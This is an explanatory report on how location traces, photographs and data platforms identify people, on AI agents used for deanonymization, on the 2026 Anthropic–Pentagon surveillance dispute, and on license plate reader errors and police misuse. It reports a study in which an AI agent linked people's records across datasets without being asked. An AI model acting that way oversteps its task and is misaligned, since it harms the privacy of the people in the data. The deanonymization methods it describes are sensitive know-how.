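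General traits such as income are harder to infer. In *HiCoTraj*, Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025) turned the location traces of 6,000 simulated people into written diaries and asked two small language models to guess each person's age group, income bracket and education. The table gives the better model's results.

| Trait | Categories | Random guessing | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25% | 44% |
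| Income | 6 | 17% | 29% |
| Education | 5 | 20% | 25% |

These results are weak, especially on the less common categories. A conventional program trained on labeled examples from the same simulation scored roughly 50% to 68% on the three traits. Both models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better, but the test would also have to use real people.

Records of who spends time together reveal relationships. In 2009 Eagle, Pentland and Lazer reported on 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who carried phones that recorded which other phones were nearby. From these records and the call logs, the researchers could infer 95% of the friendships that participants reported. Colleagues also spent many hours near each other, but friends were more often together off campus and on weekends.

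The study was small, and its phones detected each other within a few meters. Most location data is too coarse to show whether two people were talking or sitting in neighboring offices. *Urban Mobility* (2022) describes "familiar strangers", people who don't know each other but keep meeting because their commutes are so regular. Software that counted meetings would wrongly rank them alongside friends unless it gave more weight to unusual times and places.

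### Where someone will go next

Because people repeat their routines, their records also help predict where they will go. According to *Urban Mobility*, people are most likely to return to a place 24, 48 and 72 hours after they were last there. On half of all days, a person either stays in one place or goes to one other place, usually work, and returns.

In 2010 Song and colleagues calculated from the phone records of 50,000 people that an ideal program could predict a person's location in the next hour up to 93% of the time. This theoretical limit includes the many hours when people are asleep or at work, and predicting their next move is much harder.

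Wang and colleagues tested language models on this harder task, using one week of data from Shenzhen. They chose 1,000 people who moved from one place to another after 2 p.m. on the last day. For each person, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series ranked 100 places, including the one where the person went next.

| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1% |
| Language model, no earlier days | 5.6% |
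| Language model, six earlier days | 18.5% |
| Simple rule: the place the person visits most, with recent visits breaking ties | 33.0% |

Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income didn't improve the language model's predictions. Nearly 45% of the people went to a place that did not appear in their earlier records. The model was right in only 0.4% of these cases, which is worse than guessing. A week of data can therefore reveal habits but is of little use for predicting a first visit to a doctor or a lawyer.

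The ranking of methods also depended on the test. The 99 wrong answers were originally places near the person's current location. When the researchers replaced them with popular places from across the city and tested 300 people, the language model was right 64% of the time and the simple rule 44%. Each score applies only to its own list of alternatives. Someone trying to predict a real person's movements wouldn't have a list guaranteed to contain the right answer.

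### Language models that connect the clues

A person with a unique record can be found, but someone still has to match the record to a name. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can do this matching, starting with text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 Hacker News forum accounts whose owners had linked to their professional profiles. They removed the names and links, summarized the posts, and gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%), the wrong person in 25, and no one in the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

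The researchers acknowledge that these accounts were easier to identify than most because their owners had not tried to stay anonymous. The share of wrong names depends on how many accounts have an owner who can be found. If only 100 of 1,000 accounts did, and the agent named a wrong person for 7.4% of all accounts, as it did in the test, it would give 67 right names and 74 wrong ones.

In a larger test, the software had to find a person's Hacker News account from their professional profile. Set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The software also identifies more people when they write more. In a separate test on Reddit film discussions, it found 3% of people when the two sets of posts it was matching had only one film in common, but 48% when they had at least ten. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical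 obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated two famous cases. One was a 2008 study showing that a few film ratings could identify people in a dataset that Netflix had released without names. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two inexact ratings from one person and the records of 1,000 people. GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, the 2008 method 56% and Claude 4.5 53%. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

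The second case used web searches that AOL had published in 2006. The researchers chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. From these, an agent proposed 10 names that the researchers could confirm from public sources. No list of the true owners exists, so the error rate is unknown. Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In 20 constructed cases, they gave Claude 4.5 an ordinary task involving one dataset with names and one without. In 16 of them, it linked records of the same person across the two datasets. Instructions to protect privacy reduced such linking but made the agents worse at their task.

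Photographs can reveal a location even if the file doesn't include the phone's coordinates. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes a trend from April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT pictures of dim bars and street corners, and it often named the place correctly. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), most of the 13 models tested were better than people without special training at identifying where photographs were taken.

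Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *Not Where You Think* by removing famous landmarks and anything else that directly revealed the place. They used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

Climate and vegetation pointed the models to the right region, and small local details narrowed down the location. Placing one photograph in four within a kilometer is a high rate for a model that has only the picture, although a kilometer is too coarse to show which house someone lives in. The other three in four were further off, so a single answer is poor evidence of where a photograph was taken. Both models were cheaper, faster versions of their makers' models, and stronger ones may do better. The test did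 not include indoor photographs.

Language models can also interpret location traces, but few researchers have measured how well. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes a study in which a model inferred a person's occupation and daily activities from a trace and wrote an account of them. The study reported no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often such accounts are correct.

Thees and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether location records can be used to name people. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, with errors and gaps like those in commercial data. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to name each volunteer using only public sources. The researchers had first searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 could be identified.

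The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Those 18 were 72% of the people who could be identified, while Krumm had named about 5% of his drivers. The agents correctly gave up in most of the cases the researchers considered impossible. They named one wrong person and, in another case, picked the wrong household because they had the wrong house number. The sample is only 19 names, so the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from about 75% to 99%.

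Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent's time costs $50 an hour, so the same money would pay for less than three minutes of an agent's work. At $2.24 each, attempting to name the owners of a million phones would cost about $2.2 million, though the researchers caution that directory websites might block searches on that scale.

Real location data could make people easier or harder to identify. It would include visits to clubs and restaurants, which give more clues, but its coordinates might be less accurate. The Swiss test benefited from a national register that shows how many homes each building contains, and 33 of the volunteers were named on a company website. People who live in large apartment buildings and have little about them online would be harder to identify.

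## Combining sources with data platforms and AI agents

The AI agents in the Swiss test had only simulated phone locations and public websites. An investigator at a government agency may also have license plate sightings, vehicle registrations, arrest records, visa applications and addresses bought from data brokers. A data platform is software that joins such databases so that one search returns everything they hold on a person.

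### How separate records become one profile

Two databases are easy to join when they share an identifier. A state's vehicle registry, for example, connects a plate sighting to the owner's name and address. The owner's driver's license number leads to a photograph, and a phone number on an old police report leads to call records.

Many records have no identifier in common, or contain a mistake in it. Clerks misspell names, people move, and one Arabic name can have several English spellings. Matching software therefore estimates how likely it is that two records describe the same person. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. It needs two numbers for each field, such as name or birth date:

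- *m*, how often the field agrees when both records are about the same person
- *u*, how often it agrees by chance when they are about different people

Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

Suppose an investigator looks for Maria Lopez in a database of one million people that includes her. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is hers are about one to a million. Assume that one person in 5,000 shares her name, one in 25,000 her birth date and one in 100 her ZIP code. Her record would match the investigator's information on name 90% of the time, on birth date 97% and on ZIP code 80%.

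| What agrees | Odds of a match | Chance it is her |
|---|---|---|
| Name and ZIP code | 0.000001 × 4,500 × 80 = 0.36 | 26% |
| Name and birth date | 0.000001 × 4,500 × 24,250 = 109 | 99% |
| Name and birth date, but not ZIP code | 109 × 0.2 = 22 | 96% |

The first result is low because about two other people in the database share her name and ZIP code. The formula also assumes the fields are independent, an assumption that fails for a father and son with the same name at the same address. Fellegi and Sunter's method links pairs above one threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and leaves the rest for a clerk to check.

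A single wrong link can merge two people's histories, because software that links record A to record B, and B to C, treats all three as one person. Someone who later opens the profile may see no sign that part of it depends on a 26% match.

Platforms usually store the combined data as a graph, in which people, vehicles, phones and addresses are points and the relationships between them are lines. A line might mean that a person owns a car or that two phones spent a night at the same address. An investigator can then search for everyone within two steps of a suspect. If each person is linked to 50 others, two steps can reach 2,500 people and three steps 125,000, so a connection to a suspect means little by itself.

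### Platforms in use

Palantir, an American software company, sells the best-known data platforms. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how, well before language models, intelligence agencies used tools such as Palantir's Gotham to combine data and work out people's routines and associates. The immigration agency ICE used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link government and commercial records and find unknown connections among people and organizations.

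In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help choose whom to deport, track departures in near real time and manage cases. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on the user guide for a related tool, ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. ICE also buys phone location data, and it is reasonable to suspect that this data reaches ELITE's map, but that is an inference.

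Other platforms join plate sightings to purchased records. Thomson Reuters sells CLEAR, an investigation database of addresses, phone numbers and vehicle registrations, and in 2018 one of its subsidiaries contracted to give ICE access to billions of plate sightings as well. Records the ACLU obtained in 2019 show that more than 9,000 ICE officers had accounts for the plate data, but not how often officers combined the two sources.

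Flock Safety's version is called Nova. In May 2025, 404 Media reported, based on leaked internal material, that Nova would let police use a license plate to identify a person and that person's associates by drawing on public records, commercial data and data stolen by hackers. Flock later said it would leave out the stolen data. The leak is good evidence of what the company planned, but not of what its customers now use.

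Chinese police buy software that builds a file on each person. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public documents in 2022 and found that dozens of agencies had bought this "one person, one file" software over four years. It automatically groups images and records of the same person, which staff had to do themselves with older systems. The documents don't show how well the software worked.

The evidence is stronger from Xinjiang, where police closely monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined the code of an app that connects officers to a regional data platform. The app prompted officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity or no longer using a smartphone. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education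 and training", their term for the detention camps. It is much less certain how far other Chinese regions use their files in this way.

### What an AI agent adds

On an ordinary platform, an analyst chooses each search, but an AI agent can plan the searches itself. For example, a detective might ask whose truck was near three burglaries and whether the owner knows the man arrested at the last one. The agent would search the plate records around each address, keep the trucks that appear all three times and look up their owners. It would then check the graph for a path from each owner to the arrested man, read old police reports for both names and write a summary.

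Just Security points out that earlier tools needed analysts to sort information into categories before analyzing it, while language models can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts. An analyst can also start from a trait instead of a person and ask who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE or organize an anti-abortion rally.

The documented uses are more limited. The Department of Homeland Security's published list of its AI systems includes one that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and another that summarizes tips from the public. Vendors have demonstrated agents that do more, but the closest thing to an independent measurement is still the Swiss test, which did not use police data.

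Summaries also hide uncertainty. If the truck in the example changed hands last month, the agent may describe the wrong man in confident prose. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, a contract negotiation led to a public dispute over what AI may do with such data. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. The usage policy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could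 not see the Department's prompts or technically enforce the policy, so it had to rely on the Department to comply.

In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On surveillance, they disagreed over purchased data. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It objected to the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans.

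Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He also objected on technical grounds that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Department replied that it needed no such restriction. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Department had no interest in it (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the Department. Thayer (2026) defends that view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that when the military depends on a supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses.

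On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

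OpenAI announced its own agreement the next day. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists mass domestic surveillance among the company's red lines, but the contract allowed "all lawful purposes". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contract's original wording mentioned only "private information", which did not rule out the use of data bought from brokers.

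On March 2, OpenAI and the Department of War added a clause to their agreement, printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The Department "understands" the clause to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

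The clause covers purchased data, the issue on which Anthropic's talks had stalled. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken it, because an agency that searches a large dataset for other reasons may still collect information on Americans. EFF makes the same criticism. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Department could read it as a restatement of existing law. By May 2026 the Department had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

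Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the date on the formal designation, "I think we are very close here".

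On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Department's decision was reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations. According to undisputed evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic cannot shut down a model once the Department has it. But a model can refuse a request, as a commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

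The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Going into December 2026, one designation stood and a court had struck down the other. Neither court had decided whether AI analysis of purchased data is surveillance.

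### Whether analyzing lawful data is surveillance

The Department and its critics define "surveillance" differently. A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Bang and Gallagher describe, found that agencies treat purchased data as publicly available information that they can analyze without a warrant. On this view, whether something is surveillance depends on how an agency gets the data, and buying records that anyone can buy doesn't count. Task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it ignored such sources.

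Just Security argues that an agency has surveilled Americans if it ends up with detailed records of their movements and associations, whether it bought the data or demanded it. The 2022 report gives this argument some support, since it acknowledges that purchased data can reveal intimate details and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives.

Suppose an agency buys a month of phone location data and asks an AI agent to find foreign spies by listing phones that visited both a military base and a certain consulate. Some of the phones belong to Americans, and the agent writes a profile of each owner. This counts as surveillance if the result matters, but not if only the method of acquisition does. Under OpenAI's clause, the answer depends on whether the tracking of those Americans was deliberate.

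The Department's assurance that the law already bars mass surveillance is therefore of little help, because the Department's definition of mass surveillance excludes the disputed case. The critics' definition includes it but needs a line between surveillance and ordinary research. In its 2024 rules for purchased data, the government tried to draw one based on whether a dataset shows Americans' pattern of life or holds a "substantial" volume of identifying information about them, with each agency deciding what is substantial.

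Experts disagree about whether the rules need fixing and who should fix them. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects to leaving the decision to either the Pentagon or a company. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thinks it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but also wants clearer rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers existing policy sufficient and blames the dispute mostly on personalities and politics.

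### How much human work remains

Amodei's warning assumes that a shortage of labor was the last thing protecting most people. There is some historical support for this. According to Just Security, the US Army used about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, or roughly one agent for every 67 files. At the Swiss test's price of $2.24 per attempt, running an AI agent once on each of 100,000 people would cost $224,000. The Army's agents infiltrated meetings and could learn things that no database holds, but much of a file is names, addresses and associates.

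Making data easier to analyze doesn't correct its errors. In 2019 the marketing researchers Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested audiences that data brokers sell to advertisers, and only about 42% of the people labeled male were men, which is worse than chance. Government records are more reliable but still contain serious errors. In a California case decided the same year, ICE had withdrawn 771 of 12,797 requests (6%) that jails hold people for deportation, because the people were US citizens or could not be deported for some other reason. That figure includes only the mistakes that ICE caught. An appeals court later set aside the ruling in that case.

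AI agents are also limited by access. They cannot search a database that their operator isn't allowed to open, though a purchase or a new agreement between agencies can quickly remove that obstacle. In August 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and got about 47,000, less than 4%. Some of the shortfall came from incomplete requests that the IRS could not match to a taxpayer. A federal judge temporarily blocked further sharing that November.

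People still have to check the results, as they would with false alarms from a national camera network. If software wrongly flagged 5% of a million people, checking the 50,000 false matches at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours. A national agency could assign enough staff to do that for an important search, but not for every question an analyst types.

Checks therefore protect people only if an agency does them. Just Security notes that analysts tend to trust a computer's output and may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. According to the Xinjiang bulletin, officials sent almost two-thirds of the people flagged that week to the camps.

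## Errors, misuse and effects on crime

License plate readers have the best-documented errors of the systems described so far, because several police departments have counted those errors. Criminal cases have also exposed officers who used the readers for private reasons. The evidence on whether cameras reduce crime is older and more limited.

### Why most alerts can be false

A license plate reader that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alerts, because almost none of the cars it photographs are wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 vehicles pass a town's cameras and 20 of them are on a hotlist. If the system catches 95% of the listed vehicles and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, it will produce 19 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

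- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.0005 ≈ 50

Suppose a system checks 100,000 cars, 20 of which are wanted. If it flags 95% of the wanted cars and correctly ignores 99.95% of the rest, it produces 19 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 72% of its alerts are false. If 200 of the cars were wanted, the same system would produce 190 true alerts and about 50 false ones, and only about 21% would be false.

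A misread plate causes a false alert only if the wrong characters match a plate on the list. Flock claims that its cameras read 93% of plates correctly. At that rate they would misread about 7,000 of the 100,000 plates, so the 50 false alerts would require one misread in 140 to match. Cameras tend to confuse similar characters, such as 2 and 7. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations firm, explains that this makes a match with a wanted plate more likely than random errors would. The firm also points out that Flock's other published figure, 96%, is for single characters. At that rate, the cameras would read only about 75% of seven-character plates without a mistake (0.96⁷). Flock has not published the tests behind its figures.

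Some false alerts come from a setting that police asked for. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an explanation of why a search for the plate 34 DTM flagged a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. Officers sometimes have only part of a plate, so the system also reports partial matches, and officers have to notice the difference themselves.

### What police departments counted

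The Roseville Police Department in California examined 1,427 alerts that license plate cameras issued in 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%). The 71% is a share of the alerts, not of all plates the cameras read. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the cameras also failed to flag some wanted cars, which the count leaves out.

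None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher in Roseville first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. An officer must then read the plate on the car itself and confirm it with the dispatcher. Flock blames the errors on older cameras that Roseville had mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. That may be true, but showing it would require similar counts from other towns.

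Roseville received about two such alerts a day, few enough to check each one. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to a police report described in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 100 hours a day. Officers reportedly left some stolen-car alerts switched off because there were so many.

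Better cameras would not fix errors in the hotlist. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the commission's inspector general, covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million plate reads. Among alerts from cameras inside patrol cars, the inspector general found 161 cases in which the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. One cause is that a recovered car can stay on the list. Another 337 alerts led officers to stolen cars, so about a third of the alerts with one of these two results were wrong.

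That fraction is rough because officers took no action, or recorded none, on 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that set off alerts, and the review does not report how many of the 161 cars they stopped. It also recorded 74 arrests from 68 stops. In 46 of those stops, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means drawing guns and calling for backup. Officers who use the same tactics after a false alert endanger an innocent driver.

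### Wrongful stops

In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2 and reported his pickup as stolen. Police held him at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Da Costa reports in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* that he received a $35,000 settlement.

In San Diego the following year, police arrested three people in the wrong car, although the camera had made no mistake. Police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number, so they searched by the car's appearance. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man* (Marx and Hargrove, 2026) reports that one of the three spent a month in jail.

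The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, used news reports and court records to collect 27 cases since 2018 in which police using plate readers stopped innocent motorists. In *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), it attributes about a third of them to machine error and the rest to officers who entered wrong information or misinterpreted the results. Officers drew their guns in nearly two-thirds of the cases. The list had grown to 37 by the fall. That is very few compared with 20 billion plate reads a month, but the firm found only one town, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published such errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert, because the data was wrong.

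### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) describes the police chief of a town near Jefferson, Georgia, who searched for his former girlfriend's car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The woman, who was in Jefferson, couldn't understand how he always knew where she had been. The chief died before he could stand trial.

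The newspaper found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. A Florida deputy allegedly put an actress he had met at work on a watchlist, then nearly caused a head-on crash while racing to stop her. A Wisconsin officer who has pleaded not guilty allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had been to an abortion clinic and labeled his searches "welfare" checks.

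David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Flock, told the newspaper that misuse was "truly a nonissue" because so few officers were involved. Fifty officers are about one in 2,800 of Flock's 140,000 active users. However, the count includes only officers who were caught, and one officer can run many searches. The Institute for Justice's wider collection, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), had 197 entries by September, including wrongful stops. The institute also reports that an Indiana deputy faces more than 400 felony charges over an alleged 6,000 searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others.

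Georgia has had an unusual number of prosecutions over misuse of license plate readers. In July 2026 the state charged five former officers after an audit of their searches (WSB-TV, *5 ex-Georgia police officers charged in misuse of license plate reader data*, 2026). In August, police arrested four former employees of the Savannah department (FOX 5 Atlanta, *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras*, 2026). Two more former officers were arrested in November, and by then WSB-TV had reported on at least 40 Georgia officers under arrest or investigation (WSB-TV, *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras*, 2026).

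This doesn't show that Georgia's officers behave worse than others. Georgia has made misuse of a plate reader a crime, and many states have not. In Idaho, the attorney general said he could not prosecute a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day, partly because misuse was not a crime in itself. Georgia departments had also begun to look for misuse. In April, Flock released an optional tool that scans search logs for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) connects the firings and arrests to these new audits.

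### What audit logs catch

Flock's software records every search, with the officer's stated reason. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reviews dozens of cases and concludes that most came to light only after a victim complained. Some victims had looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs from towns that release them. Reporters found other cases by noticing odd patterns in public logs. The logs already contained evidence that nobody in the department had examined.

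Poor entries in the search logs also limit what an audit can find. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave one of three reasons ("cj", "stolen" or "inv") for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, found that police had linked fewer than 3% of searches to a criminal case. The title of Collins (2026), *'I don't remember the case number leave me alone'*, comes from another officer's entry. The Los Angeles police department has published one audit of its plate readers, in 2022. Its technology staff check search terms every month but do not look for misconduct.

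Police departments that audit their searches report varying results. An audit in Pasadena, California, found no misuse. Atlanta examined 115,578 searches and flagged about 79 for review, or 0.07% (Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). A flagged search may be legitimate, and an audit would probably miss an officer who searched for an ex-wife once and typed a plausible reason.

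Only about one agency in four had turned on Flock's scanning tool by August. That month the company announced stricter controls, including automatic review of abnormal searches. But van Pelt reports in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* that Flock responded to two Georgia prosecutions by removing officers' names from the audit logs, which makes it harder for outsiders to connect many searches to one officer.

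### Searches for agencies without access

Local officers have also run searches on behalf of outside agencies, as the ACLU found in Denver. In May 2026, San Francisco police discovered that a regional intelligence center had searched their license plate records 299 times over about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department then ended the center's access. The log names only the center, so an auditor can recognize such a search only if the stated reason mentions the outside agency. Los Angeles police searched their logs for "ICE" and "immigration" in July 2025 and found nothing, but an officer hiding such a request would have avoided those words.

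Other outside agencies could search license plate records because a local government had left a sharing setting on. In about one month of 2025, agencies outside California ran more than 364,000 searches that included Ventura County's records (Hoodline's *Ventura County Plate Reader Snafu Lets Outsiders Snoop Local Drivers* (2026)). Most were probably nationwide searches that checked Ventura's cameras along with thousands of others. County officials didn't notice for months. In Washington State, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights found from public records that at least eight agencies gave the US Border Patrol direct access at some point in 2025 (*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025)).

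### Effects on crime

Supporters of plate readers can point to solved cases, such as the Brown University shooting. To learn whether the readers reduce crime overall, researchers have to compare places with and without them. Lum and colleagues did this in 2011 in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions, sending patrols with readers to a random half of 30 high-crime areas. They found no effect on car theft or crime in general.

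In Mesa, Arizona, Taylor, Koper and Woods had a car-theft unit patrol randomly chosen routes with and without license plate readers. Officers with readers checked many times more plates and found more stolen cars, but thefts fell only on routes where officers checked plates by hand, and only briefly. The study had federal funding. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, ran a 2018 trial there in which patrol cars with readers detected 140% more stolen cars, although more than a third of the hits were misreads.

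These results suggest that readers help police find stolen cars without doing much to deter thieves. All three trials used small numbers of readers, so they may understate what a dense network of fixed cameras can do. In 2019, Koper and Lum found some evidence that large deployments raise the share of car thefts and robberies that police solve. Their study was not randomized, so other changes in policing could explain part of the increase.

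Ordinary video cameras have been studied for longer. Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations in 2019 and found that crime fell about 13% in areas with cameras relative to similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in parking lots, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Ashby examined 251,195 crimes on British railways and found that video was useful in investigating 29% of them. Police solved those crimes more often, though cases with good video may have been easier to solve anyway. In Dallas, Jung and Wheeler found that cameras raised clearance rates mainly for theft and that the effect faded with time.

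Vendors make much larger claims. Flock said in 2024 that police used its technology to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Police solve about one in five of the violent and property crimes that the FBI tracks, so the claim, taken literally, would mean that they used Flock in about half of the cases they solved. Flock employees wrote the study behind the claim. One of the academics who had overseen it later told 404 Media that the police data was too incomplete for meaningful analysis.

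Flock also says that 42% of its customers recover more than half of the stolen vehicles in their area, according to *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras* from NOTUS. Insurance investigators estimated that owners or police recovered about 85% of the cars stolen nationwide in 2023, so recovering half is not unusual. The company's count of more than 10,000 missing people located since 2025 could represent a large benefit, but it doesn't show how many of them police would have found without the cameras. In 2025, Oak Park's oversight board found "no evidence whatsoever" that Flock's cameras had played a meaningful part in any investigation there. The village then ended its contract, as many others have.

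Like the vendors' figures, the Los Angeles review has no comparison group. The recovery of 337 cars benefited their owners, but nobody can say how many would have turned up within a few days anyway.

### Whether being watched changes lawful behavior

People who think the police are watching may stay away from a protest, a clinic or a controversial website. The best-known evidence comes from changes in internet use after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting internet data on a vast scale. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations and found a drop of about 20%. Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

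Both studies measured what people did, which makes them stronger than surveys. But they used total traffic, so they can't show who stopped reading or why, and public interest in terrorism may have been changing for other reasons. Stoycheff (2016) tested individuals in an online experiment. She reminded some participants about government monitoring, then asked how willing they were to comment on a news story about US airstrikes. The reminder made participants with minority opinions less willing to comment if they thought the monitoring was justified. The experiment had only 255 participants and measured what they said they would do.

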